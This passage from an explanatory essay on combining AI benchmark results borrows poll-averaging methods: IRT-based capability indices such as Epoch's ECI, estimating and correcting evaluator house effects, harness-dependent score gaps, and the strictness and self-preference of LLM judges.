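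CAISI (2026) used the simplest version in its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Every model has a capability and every question has a difficulty, and the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(capability − difficulty))).

The formula is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches out gaps near 0% and 100%. The log-odds of a correct answer equal the capability minus the difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five domains, and converted the capabilities to an Elo-like scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

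Because CAISI works with individual questions, it can estimate a benchmark score from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on a set of hacking challenges is one such estimate. It is reasonable to include in CAISI's own table, but another averager should treat it like a modelled poll and leave it out.

These fits can also go wrong. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Standard estimation tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the faster tools could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when their capabilities were unusually distributed. AI benchmarks usually have few models and many questions, the reverse of school exams. CAISI's fit covers 35 models, which is few by the standards of educational testing, though its one-parameter version has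 less to estimate than the more elaborate ones.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

Many evaluators publish only an overall percentage, so the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. This requires one more parameter, because a benchmark usually mixes easy and hard questions. If half of a benchmark's questions have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty +2, a model with capability 0 scores 50% and a model with capability 1 scores 61%. If every question had difficulty 0, the second model would score 73%. Mixing difficulties flattens the curve of score against capability, by an amount that differs between benchmarks.

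Epoch AI therefore gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

The difficulty is the capability at which a model's expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point.

The three example models show how this links two benchmarks. The calculation assumes for now that both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and it uses only the independent tester's scores. Model B's 88.1% on the easy benchmark is 2.0 in log-odds, and its 62.2% on the hard one is 0.5. B's capability is the same on both benchmarks, so the hard one must be 1.5 harder. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, the hard one's is 1.5, and B's capability is 2.0. A's 81.8% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of 1.5, and C's 73.1% gives it 1.0, so B now ranks first, as it should.

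We can't tell from B's scores alone whether the slopes are equal. The hard benchmark's difficulty, estimated from B's score, would be 1.0 if its slope were 0.5 and 1.75 if its slope were 2. The slope also changes the expected score for A, which nobody has tested on the hard benchmark. That score is 56% with a slope of 0.5, 50% with a slope of 1 and 38% with a slope of 2.

Model C's developer tested it on both benchmarks, which gives another estimate of the gap between them. C scored 80.2% and 47.5%, or 1.4 and −0.1 in log-odds, so the gap is again 1.5. C is 0.6 below B on both benchmarks, as equal slopes predict. This assumes that any inflation in the developer's scores is the same on both benchmarks, which is a weaker assumption than that the scores themselves are accurate.

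Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two real benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model at 140, the exponent for WeirdML is 0.08 × (140 − 145.4) = −0.43, which gives an expected score of 39%. For ARC-AGI it is 0.21 × (140 − 145.4) = −1.13, which gives 24%. (Epoch AI reports 25%, presumably from an unrounded slope.) The same calculation for other capabilities gives:

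| Capability (ECI) | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 24% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Going from an expected score of 20% to one of 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI is very informative over a narrow range and nearly useless outside it. Between 140 and 150 ECI, ARC-AGI separates models much better, with a gap of 48 points compared with 20 on WeirdML. Between 160 and 170, the gap is 4 points on ARC-AGI and 11 on WeirdML.

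### Noise, priors and anchors

Actual scores don't fall exactly on the curve, so the ECI needs a description of how far they stray. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which describes quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level, defined as the standard deviation when the expected score is 50%. The noise shrinks towards the ends of the scale:

standard deviation = 2 × noise level × √(expected score × (1 − expected score)).

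With a noise level of 10 points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Because a beta distribution can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, Epoch first changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%.

Before it is fitted to any data, Epoch's model assumes a typical noise level of roughly 10 points. Sampling error on a 500-question test would be only about 2 points. The rest covers everything else that makes a score differ from the curve, including differences in harness, a model's particular strengths and a developer's choice of settings. Epoch's model has no separate term for who ran the test, so a house effect ends up either in the noise or in the capability estimate.

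The same amount of noise in a score shifts the ECI estimate more on a benchmark with a shallow curve. Near the middle of the curve, 10 points of noise correspond to about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. The fit automatically accounts for this, so a score on a steep, consistent benchmark moves a model's estimate more than a score on a shallow, erratic one.

Epoch estimates all the quantities together with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior, a range of plausible values for each quantity, and narrow it down using the data. The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so they barely favour one value over another. The fit does not use release dates, developers or computing power. For slopes and noise levels, Epoch estimates the typical value across all benchmarks and moves the estimates for benchmarks with few scores towards it, which is known as shrinkage. Slopes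 must be positive, so a more capable model always has a higher expected score.

The data can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. To fix the scale during the fit, Epoch makes the difficulties sum to zero and sets the geometric mean of the slopes to 1. It then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

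The two anchor models have no error bars because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. For example, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Only the differences between values are meaningful, and according to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI also warns that it may revisit the anchors and that a model's value can change when it adds new results for other models.

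*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, describes an earlier fit. It used the same curve but looked for the single best set of values by least squares, with a mild penalty on extreme ones, and set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to zero. It covered 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. Its capability values look very different from today's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, but they convert easily. Claude 3 Opus had 1.67, which becomes

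130 + 20 × (1.67 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81) = 126.7.

Epoch's later figure for the same model is 126.5. GPT-4o's converted score is 129.0, compared with a later figure of 128.8, and the original GPT-4's is 125.0, compared with 126.2. The change of method and the extra data barely changed the scores of these older models.

New and very hard benchmarks are more of a problem. According to the paper, its estimates of their difficulty are probably too high, because few models do well on them and most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Suppose the only informative score on a new benchmark is 5%, from a model at 150. The estimated difficulty would be 164 with ARC-AGI's slope and 187 with WeirdML's. Higher scores are needed to tell which is closer. The current Bayesian version at least reports a range of difficulties instead of a single value.

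### One number per model

The ECI assumes that a single number per model predicts its scores on every benchmark, apart from noise. Since all the slopes are positive, a model with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every test in the table, so the formula cannot describe a model that is better than another at coding but worse at understanding images. Epoch AI calls the assumption over-simplified. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that it fails once people are included, since most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and hardly better than chance on tests like GPQA, while many models do the opposite.

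An index that compares models tested on different benchmarks depends on this assumption. When the fit places Model A at 1.5, it uses A's score on the easy benchmark to predict how A would do on the hard one. The Intelligence Index doesn't need the assumption because it defines which benchmarks it counts and runs every model on all of them.

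## Estimating and removing house effects

Model A scored 81.8% and 87.0% on the easy benchmark in two evaluations whose only known difference was the evaluator. The ECI's published equation has no term for the evaluator. Poll averagers routinely correct for such differences, but their method relies on many firms polling the same race at about the same time. Such overlap is much rarer in AI evaluation.

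### The polling procedure

Silver Bulletin estimates house effects in a loop:

1. Compute the average over time from the unadjusted polls.
2. Measure how far each firm's polls are from that average, on average.
3. Subtract part of this gap from each of the firm's polls.
4. Recompute the average from the adjusted polls, measure the firms' gaps from the new average, and repeat until the numbers settle.

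Suppose a president's approval stays at 46% for three weeks. Firm S always finds 46% and firm T always finds 50%. Both firms poll in the first two weeks, but only T polls in the third. The raw average goes from 48 to 50, which looks like a rise in approval. If the averager subtracts the whole gap each time, the loop gives:

| Pass | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Estimated effect of S | Estimated effect of T |
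|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw polls | 48.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | −2.0 | +1.3 |
| After one correction | 48.3 | 48.3 | 48.7 | −2.3 | +1.6 |
| After two corrections | 48.4 | 48.4 | 48.4 | −2.4 | +1.6 |

Two corrections remove the false rise, but the level is still wrong. The polls show that T is 4 points above S, but not which firm is right. The loop settles at 48.4, the plain average of the five polls, which is closer to T's results because T polled more often.

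An averager therefore has to decide which firms define a house effect of zero. Silver Bulletin calls this zero point "true north" and gives highly rated firms more influence over it. For its congressional average, it also excludes polls with partisan sponsors when calculating true north. If S were the only trusted firm in the example, T's house effect would be +4 and the average would be 46 in all three weeks.

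Silver Bulletin's *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* lists the house effects its model used in late September 2024, measured on Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump. Rasmussen Reports had a house effect of −2.6, so the model adjusted a Rasmussen poll with Trump ahead by 1 to Harris ahead by about 2. Ipsos had +1.9. The New York Times/Siena poll had −0.06, but this isn't independent evidence that it was accurate, because highly rated pollsters like this one largely determine the zero point.

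Silver Bulletin also estimates a separate house effect for each candidate's share. YouGov's effects were −0.6 points for Harris and −0.5 points for Trump, because its polls found more undecided and third-party voters than average. Its effect on the margin was close to zero.

### Subtracting only part of the gap

A firm that has published one poll may be 4 points from the average by chance. Silver Bulletin subtracts only a small part of the gap for such a firm, and nearly all of it for a firm that polls constantly. It hasn't published the exact formula, but the usual form of this kind of shrinkage is

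adjustment = n / (n + k) × raw gap,

where n is the amount of polling the firm has done and k controls how quickly the averager comes to trust the gap. A sensible value of k is the variance of a single poll's random error divided by the variance of true house effects across firms. If random errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and house effects one of 1.5, then k = 9 / 2.25 = 4. The averager subtracts 20% of the gap after one poll, 50% after four and 75% after twelve. Pollster R's gap of 4 points in the first example became an adjustment of 3, which is what this formula gives after twelve polls.

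The formula pulls a firm with little data towards zero, which is a reasonable default for a neutral firm. Silver Bulletin starts partisan polls somewhere else. Besides the 1.7-point lean towards the sponsor in the congressional average, it assumes one of about 3 points in presidential races, and none for approval ratings. With a starting assumption, the formula becomes

adjustment = (n × raw gap + k × starting assumption) / (n + k).

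With k = 4 and a starting assumption of 1.7 points, a partisan firm whose first poll is 5 points too favourable to its side gets an adjustment of 2.4 points. A partisan firm with twenty polls that match everyone else's on average gets 0.3 points. The starting assumption strongly affects a new firm's adjustment, but its influence nearly disappears as the firm publishes more polls.

### Four definitions of a house effect

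The loop measures house effects against other polls. Branstetter and colleagues describe this and three other approaches:

| How to define the house effect | Problem in polling | Use for AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| By its causes, such as the firm's methods | Firms often keep their methods private | Possible, by rerunning a model under different settings |
| By the gap from the election result | The result comes too late for a forecast | No equivalent result exists |
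| By the gap from other polls, assuming that the leans sum to zero or some other value | Fails if the whole industry misses in one direction | Possible where evaluators overlap |
| By the firm's errors in past elections | The firm may have changed its methods | No record of past errors exists |

They chose past elections for their own forecasts, which meant sorting more than 1,500 versions of pollsters' names into 481 organisations. They then averaged each pollster's past errors, and acknowledge that this mixes house effects with sampling error. The correction moved the Florida polls used in their October 2012 forecast about 2 points towards the Democrat, and those used in their October 2020 forecast 1.3 points towards the Republican.

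The first approach works better for AI evaluation than for polling, because an evaluator can give the same model the same questions with a different prompt or harness, while a pollster can't interview the same public on the same day by a different method. Someone who only collects published scores can't run these tests and has to compare evaluators with each other, which can't reveal errors that all evaluators share.

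### The equation for AI scores

The previous section expressed scores in log-odds as capability minus difficulty. Adding the evaluator gives

log-odds of the score = capability − difficulty + evaluator effect + noise.

(If benchmarks have different slopes, the slope multiplies the difference between capability and difficulty.) Educational testing has long used a similar equation for essays and other work that human raters mark. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied it to nine AI models that rated social media posts for hatefulness. In that version, the log-odds of a higher rating equal the post's hatefulness, minus the difficulty of the survey question, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that rating. The evaluator effect is severity with the sign reversed, so a generous evaluator has a positive effect.

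If the independent tester defines zero in the invented data set, the two developers' effects can be read off the easy benchmark. Model A's scores are 1.9 and 1.5 in log-odds, and Model C's are 1.4 and 1.0, so both developers have an effect of +0.4. In percentage points the gaps are 5.2 and 7.1, which look different only because A is closer to 100%. Subtracting 0.4 from the developers' scores gives:

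| Developer-reported score | Reported | Log-odds | After subtracting 0.4 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy benchmark | 87.0% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 82% |
| C, easy benchmark | 80.2% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 73% |
| C, hard benchmark | 47.5% | −0.1 | −0.5 | 38% |

The last row is the useful one, because no independent tester has run C on the hard benchmark.

Subtracting the whole gap is right only if the scores contain no noise, as in this invented example. If the easy benchmark had 200 questions and the two runs' errors were independent, the gap between C's two scores would have a standard error of about 0.24. If developers' effects typically varied by about 0.3 around zero, the averager should subtract about 61% of the gap, or 0.25. C's adjusted score on the hard benchmark would then be 41%. If the averager instead assumed from the start that developers' scores lean upwards, as with partisan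 polls, the adjusted score would be nearer 38%.

### When only the developer has tested a model

Now suppose that the independent tester had never run Model C. Its only scores would be the developer's, 1.4 on the easy benchmark and −0.1 on the hard one. The difficulties are 0 and 1.5, so both scores imply that C's capability plus its developer's effect is 1.4. These three explanations fit equally well:

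| C's capability | Developer's effect | Predicted log-odds, easy | Predicted log-odds, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | +0.4 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | +1.0 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

More benchmarks wouldn't help, because every new developer-reported score would depend on the same sum. Testing more of the developer's own models wouldn't help either, because each would add an unknown capability. Separating the two terms requires either a score for C from someone else or the developer's scores for models that others have also tested.

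The developer's scores for rival models are weaker evidence of its house effect than they seem. If C's developer ran Model B through its own harness and got 91.7%, or 2.4 in log-odds, while the independent tester got 2.0, the developer's setup would appear to add 0.4. But the developer may have tuned the setup for C, which would give C a larger boost than B. An averager would need a separate term for developers testing their own models, and estimating it again requires outside tests of those models. Most developers don't even report scores for rivals from their own setup, as *The novelty exposed* found for open-weight models.

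The correction also assumes that a developer's advantage is the same on every benchmark. Suppose C would still score 38% in an independent run of the hard benchmark, but the developer's advantage there is 1.2 in log-odds instead of 0.4. The developer would then report 0.7, or 67%. The averager would subtract the 0.4 found on the easy benchmark and get 0.3, or 57%, which is 19 points too high. The scores on the easy benchmark are the same in both cases, so the averager can't detect the error from the overlap.

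The response curve would give a hint, since it predicts 38% for C on the hard benchmark. But C might really be better at hard tasks than at easy ones, and the averager can't rule that out without an independent run.

Poll averagers mostly avoid this problem by comparing each firm with others that ask the same question. An AI index should likewise estimate evaluator effects separately for each kind of benchmark where it has enough overlap.

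### How much overlap there is

The *Evaluation Cards* audit by Reuel and colleagues gives the best picture of how often evaluators overlap. It covers 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, across 635 benchmarks and with results from 30 organisations. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported results. Both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported on 180 pairs, or 0.4%, so an index built from these data would have to estimate every developer's house effect from those 180.

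Organisations disagreed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups of results (51.9%). Reuel and colleagues also report that 7.2% of all pairs with results from more than one party showed a difference that large. The percentages have different denominators, and the higher one is the better guide to how often comparable results disagree.

Even so, the 5% threshold doesn't account for random error, so 51.9% isn't the share of cases with a house effect. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Scores varied by about as much when it kept the setup the same.

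The audit also shows why disagreements are hard to trace to their causes. For the 180 pairs with both kinds of report, the outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, and the developers filled in none. The share of results that come only from developers was 15.1% for benchmarks that test models as agents, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Developer and outside results overlap least on agent benchmarks, where an averager probably needs the overlap most because scores depend heavily on the harness.

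### Small gaps on GPQA

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for one leading model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
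| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch tested each gap separately, found none statistically significant, and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. But a test with a standard error of 2 or 3 points can't reliably detect a lean of 1 point. Combining the models gives an average gap of +0.66 points with a standard error of about 0.96, so a lean from −1.2 to +2.5 points is compatible with the data.

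Mistral's figure doesn't belong in the average, because Mistral hadn't published a score and Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. Without it, the average gap is +1.14 points, and six of the seven gaps are positive. The estimated standard error of this average is about 1.0, but that is probably too high. Epoch's standard errors are about what a test with only 198 questions would produce, and both sides used the same questions, so much of that error cancels in the comparison. The seven gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.0, which implies a standard error of about 0.4 for their average.

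I read this as weak evidence of a small upward lean, equivalent to about 0.07 in log-odds, or a sixth of the invented developers' effect. An averager could use it as a starting assumption for multiple-choice tests, much as Silver Bulletin uses 1.7 points for partisan polls, but shouldn't apply it to all benchmarks, or to every model on this one. The comparison uses only the best model from each developer, so its eight models don't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's score was 10 points above Epoch's.

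Developers' reported scores can be biased upwards without cheating. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the reported scores of text-embedding models with the scores the same models got across a range of plausible prompts. Most reported scores were above the median for those prompts. A developer who publishes the result from the prompt that worked best in development would produce this pattern.

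### Large gaps elsewhere

The difference between harnesses can be far larger than 1 point. The early LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another, a difference of 0.6 in log-odds. Evaluators have since become more careful with multiple-choice tests, but the harness matters more in tests of agents because it supplies the model's tools. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, which tests how a model deals with simulated customers.

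Evaluators also differ in which tasks they count. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% if the evaluator counted the other 23 as failures.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined these problems in detail for eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. They reconstructed each benchmark's procedure, changed one choice at a time where they could, and measured the effect. Some of the results were extreme:

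- One benchmark limited answers to five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 it scored 81.4%.
- Another benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break in its reasoning before giving an answer. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points.
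- A third benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models through one standard harness. Nine moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

An error that affects some of an evaluator's scores more than others is not a house effect in the pollsters' sense. One evaluator's five-token limit ruined GPT-5.4's score but didn't affect other models' scores. Subtracting that evaluator's average gap would leave GPT-5.4's score badly wrong and make the others less accurate.

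Typical effects were often much smaller than extreme ones. When Berriche and colleagues changed how the software extracted the model's answer, the largest change in a score was 79.7 points, but the median among affected models was 1.3 points. This helps to reconcile the GPQA comparison with the reports of very large gaps. Most gaps are probably small, and a few are enormous because part of the evaluation failed.

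An averager should treat a consistent gap between evaluators differently from a single unusually large one. Suppose an evaluator's gaps from others on five models are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 80 points. The average gap is 17.2, and subtracting it would distort four good scores. The median is 2, which is a reasonable estimate of the house effect. The averager should investigate the 80 as a probable fault, and leave that score out if nobody can rerun the test.

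It also makes sense to estimate a separate house effect for each combination of evaluator and harness. If one institute tests some models with a simple standard harness and others with a company's own coding product, it is in effect two pollsters.

### AI judges as raters

Many newer benchmarks have no answer key and use AI models as judges to grade the answers. The choice of judge is then a second source of house effects, so two evaluators with identical harnesses can still disagree.

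Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them grade 1,400 English essays. On the Portuguese essays, the most generous judge's average mark was 219 points higher than the strictest judge's. Yet the judges agreed with human graders about equally well on which essays were better, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. An evaluator who chose a judge by its correlation with humans would therefore miss the difference in strictness.

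Strictness also changed between versions of a judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a change in all five, by up to 133 points. If an evaluator upgraded its judge between two releases, the second model's score could therefore rise or fall even if the model was no better or worse than the first. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, models with higher scores on the Intelligence Index tended to be less ready to call a post hateful, with a correlation of 0.52 across 33 models. Upgrading to a more capable judge may therefore shift scores in a predictable direction, at least on that task.

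Strictness is fairly easy to correct. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human marks were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. Regrading the same 20 essays after each version change caught four of the five shifts. Having the same judge grade an essay several times didn't improve accuracy, because the repeated marks had the same bias.

Evaluators could apply this idea to whole benchmarks. If they all ran the same two or three cheap older models through their harnesses and published the results, an averager could compare any two evaluators on shared models. This would reveal general differences between evaluators, but not whether an evaluator's setup suits only one company's models.

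Comparing answers in pairs, as tests like AA-Briefcase do, removes the effect of a judge's strictness, because a strict judge is equally strict with both answers. It doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own answers or for those of related models.

### Do judges favour themselves?

Measuring self-preference raises the same problem as separating a developer's effect from its model's capability. If a judge gives its own answers higher marks, the answers may simply be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, solved this with human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded all the answers, and three trained people also rated each answer. The researchers then fitted

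judge's rating = judge's leniency + sensitivity × human rating + own-answer bonus + same-family bonus,

with further terms for the aspect of quality and random error. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave their own answers a bonus. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between the best models. On scores that mostly ranged from 0.90 to 1.0, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, which is about the size of the bonus.

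Later work suggests that some of this self-preference isn't favouritism. A judge that got a question wrong may pick its own wrong answer because it doesn't know which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, it had no special preference for its own. Across 37,448 questions, this accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's measured self-preference fell from 54.1% to 20.0%.

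*Play Favorites* controlled for the quality of the answers but not for how hard the judge itself found the question, so its estimates may be somewhat too high. *OPOR-Bench* (2025), which tests models on writing reports about public opinion, found almost no self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 scored its own reports 0.03 higher than other models' reports, and GPT-4o scored its own 0.02 lower. On identical reports, however, DeepSeek-V3 gave an average mark of 4.02 and GPT-4o gave 3.62. On this evidence, an index builder should correct for strictness first and worry less about self-preference, except when ranking nearly tied models.

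### Panels of judges

Evaluators often use several judges to cancel individual biases, but this works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation results go out of date, points out that three ratings from the same model family aren't independent evidence. If the errors of three equally noisy judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, averaging them is only as good as averaging 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25 independent judges.

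A panel also dilutes favouritism without removing it. Suppose three judges from different companies each add 0.03 to the scores of their own company's models. Averaging reduces the bonus to 0.01, but only those three companies get it. On AA-Briefcase, any such favouritism would help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models are the judges. An evaluator can prevent this by excluding each judge from comparisons that involve its own company's models.

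Some judges are also less reliable than others, and several methods estimate this from the judges' choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which Arena uses for its ratings, treats all voters alike. Crowd-BT, designed for crowds of online workers, gives each worker an honesty level, which is the probability that the worker reports the true preference and not the opposite. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that this doesn't suit AI judges, which seldom answer perversely but often can't tell similar answers apart. Their model gives each judge a sensitivity instead:

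probability of preferring model 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−sensitivity × (quality of model 1 − quality of model 2))).

The two methods treat a poor judge differently, as this example shows:

| Quality gap between the models | Good judge (sensitivity 1) | Crowd-BT, honesty 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 92% |

Each figure is the probability that the judge prefers the better model. The two kinds of poor judge perform similarly when the models are close. When one model is far better, the insensitive judge is usually right, but the Crowd-BT judge still prefers the worse model one time in five. The insensitive judge seems more realistic for AI models. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses a similar sensitivity term and also lets it vary with the aspect of quality, since a judge may be good at assessing one aspect and poor at another.

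If these differences are ignored, more data can make confidence intervals less reliable. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, the ordinary model's intervals shrank around a biased estimate as comparisons accumulated, so they contained the true value less and less often. The intervals from the model with sensitivities contained it close to the intended 95% of the time.

But a judge's sensitivity doesn't measure its accuracy, because the method gives more weight to judges whose choices fit the panel's overall ranking. If most judges favored long answers, for example, the method would treat a judge that didn't as unreliable. Pollsters have the same true-north problem. Estimating the panel's overall lean requires outside data, such as human ratings.

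### Evaluators with a stake in the result

Outside evaluators, like developers, can have an interest in the scores. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that conflicts of interest may arise when AI companies pay these evaluators or buy their services. They cite the AI Evaluator Forum, where outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should recuse themselves.

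In its election forecasts, Silver Bulletin classifies a poll as partisan based on who sponsored it rather than which firm conducted it, because some firms work for both campaigns and neutral clients. It makes an exception for Trafalgar Group, counting all of the firm's polls as Republican because of its record of undisclosed clients.

An AI index could label each score in the same way. A test that a developer commissioned would count as developer-sponsored, even if a respected institute ran it. The institute's tests that no developer commissioned would count as independent.

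It is harder to say how large the correction should be. A campaign's poll has an obvious direction to lean, but a company that sells testing to every major developer may have no reason to favour one over another. I haven't found an estimate of how much commissioned tests lean. An averager could start by assuming they have no house effect, exclude them from the baseline for measuring house effects, and adjust the estimate using any overlap with independent tests.

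### What the missing term costs the ECI

Epoch AI's equation could easily include an evaluator effect, but leaving it out does less damage than one might expect. If a single leaderboard supplies all the scores on a benchmark and inflates every model's score equally, the fit underestimates the benchmark's difficulty, but the models' estimated capabilities don't change. This applies to most of the 45 benchmarks that Epoch runs itself or takes from leaderboards, provided that each leaderboard tests all models in the same way. The Intelligence Index is also protected because it uses one evaluator for everything.

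The 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores are more exposed to house effects, since each model's score may come from a different company. A lean that all developers share would be absorbed into the benchmark's estimated difficulty, so only differences between developers distort the ranking. On GPQA, the seven developers' gaps varied by about 1 percentage point, or roughly 0.07 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML's, a difference of that size changes the capability implied by one score by about 0.9 ECI points. The invented developers' 0.4 in log-odds would change it by 5 points. A model's ECI combines several scores, so the effect on the final number would usually be smaller.

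Epoch could estimate a developer effect by comparing its own results with developers' published scores on the 13 benchmarks it runs, and apply that estimate to the other 14. Those 14 are mostly older tests, which probably have more in common with GPQA than with agent benchmarks, so the correction would be small and fairly safe to apply. Applying it would be much riskier if Epoch began to rely on developers' scores for agent benchmarks.

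## How much weight each result and benchmark gets

After correcting each source's lean, an averager still has to decide how much each result should count. Weighting is a poor substitute for that correction. Split Ticket, an election-analysis site, gives a partisan poll two-thirds of the weight of an independent one (*Our 2024 Polling Aggregators (And How They Work)*, 2024). On the easy benchmark, Model A's developer reported 87.0% and the independent tester found 81.8%. Split Ticket's rule gives an average of (81.8 + 0.67 × 87.0) / 1.67 = 83.9, compared with a plain average of 84.4. The lower weight removes only 0.5 of the 2.6 points that the developer's score adds to the independent result. Split Ticket therefore also shifts partisan polls away from the sponsor's party. Weights are better suited to random error, which is much larger in a careless small test than in a careful large one.

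### The influence score

Silver Bulletin calculates an influence score for each poll from the pollster's rating, the sample size and the poll's age. The rating combines the pollster's past accuracy with whether it belongs to professional organisations that promote disclosure. The January 2026 ratings cover more than 500 pollsters, with The Washington Post first and Marquette second, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026).

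Split Ticket shows how much a pollster's rating can matter with an example in which three firms each poll 800 likely voters in Georgia on the same day. The New York Times/Siena poll, rated 3.0 out of 3.0, gets full weight. Redfield & Wilton, rated 1.8, gets 53% of that, and Clout Research, rated 0.7, gets 16%. Split Ticket doesn't publish the exact function, but dividing the rating by 3 and raising the result to the power 1.25 reproduces both percentages. It calls the function a design choice with no right answer.

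Sample size counts for less in poll averages than textbook statistics would suggest. If random sampling were the only source of error, a poll of 4,000 people would deserve four times the weight of a poll of 1,000. Many averagers weight polls by the square root of sample size instead, which gives the larger poll only twice the weight. plusminus4's *How Our Polling Averages Work* describes this rule with a cap at 5,000 respondents, which stops huge low-quality panels from dominating the average. Silver Bulletin estimates the importance of sample size from data and also finds strongly diminishing returns, which it suggests may be due to the complicated ways pollsters weight their respondents.

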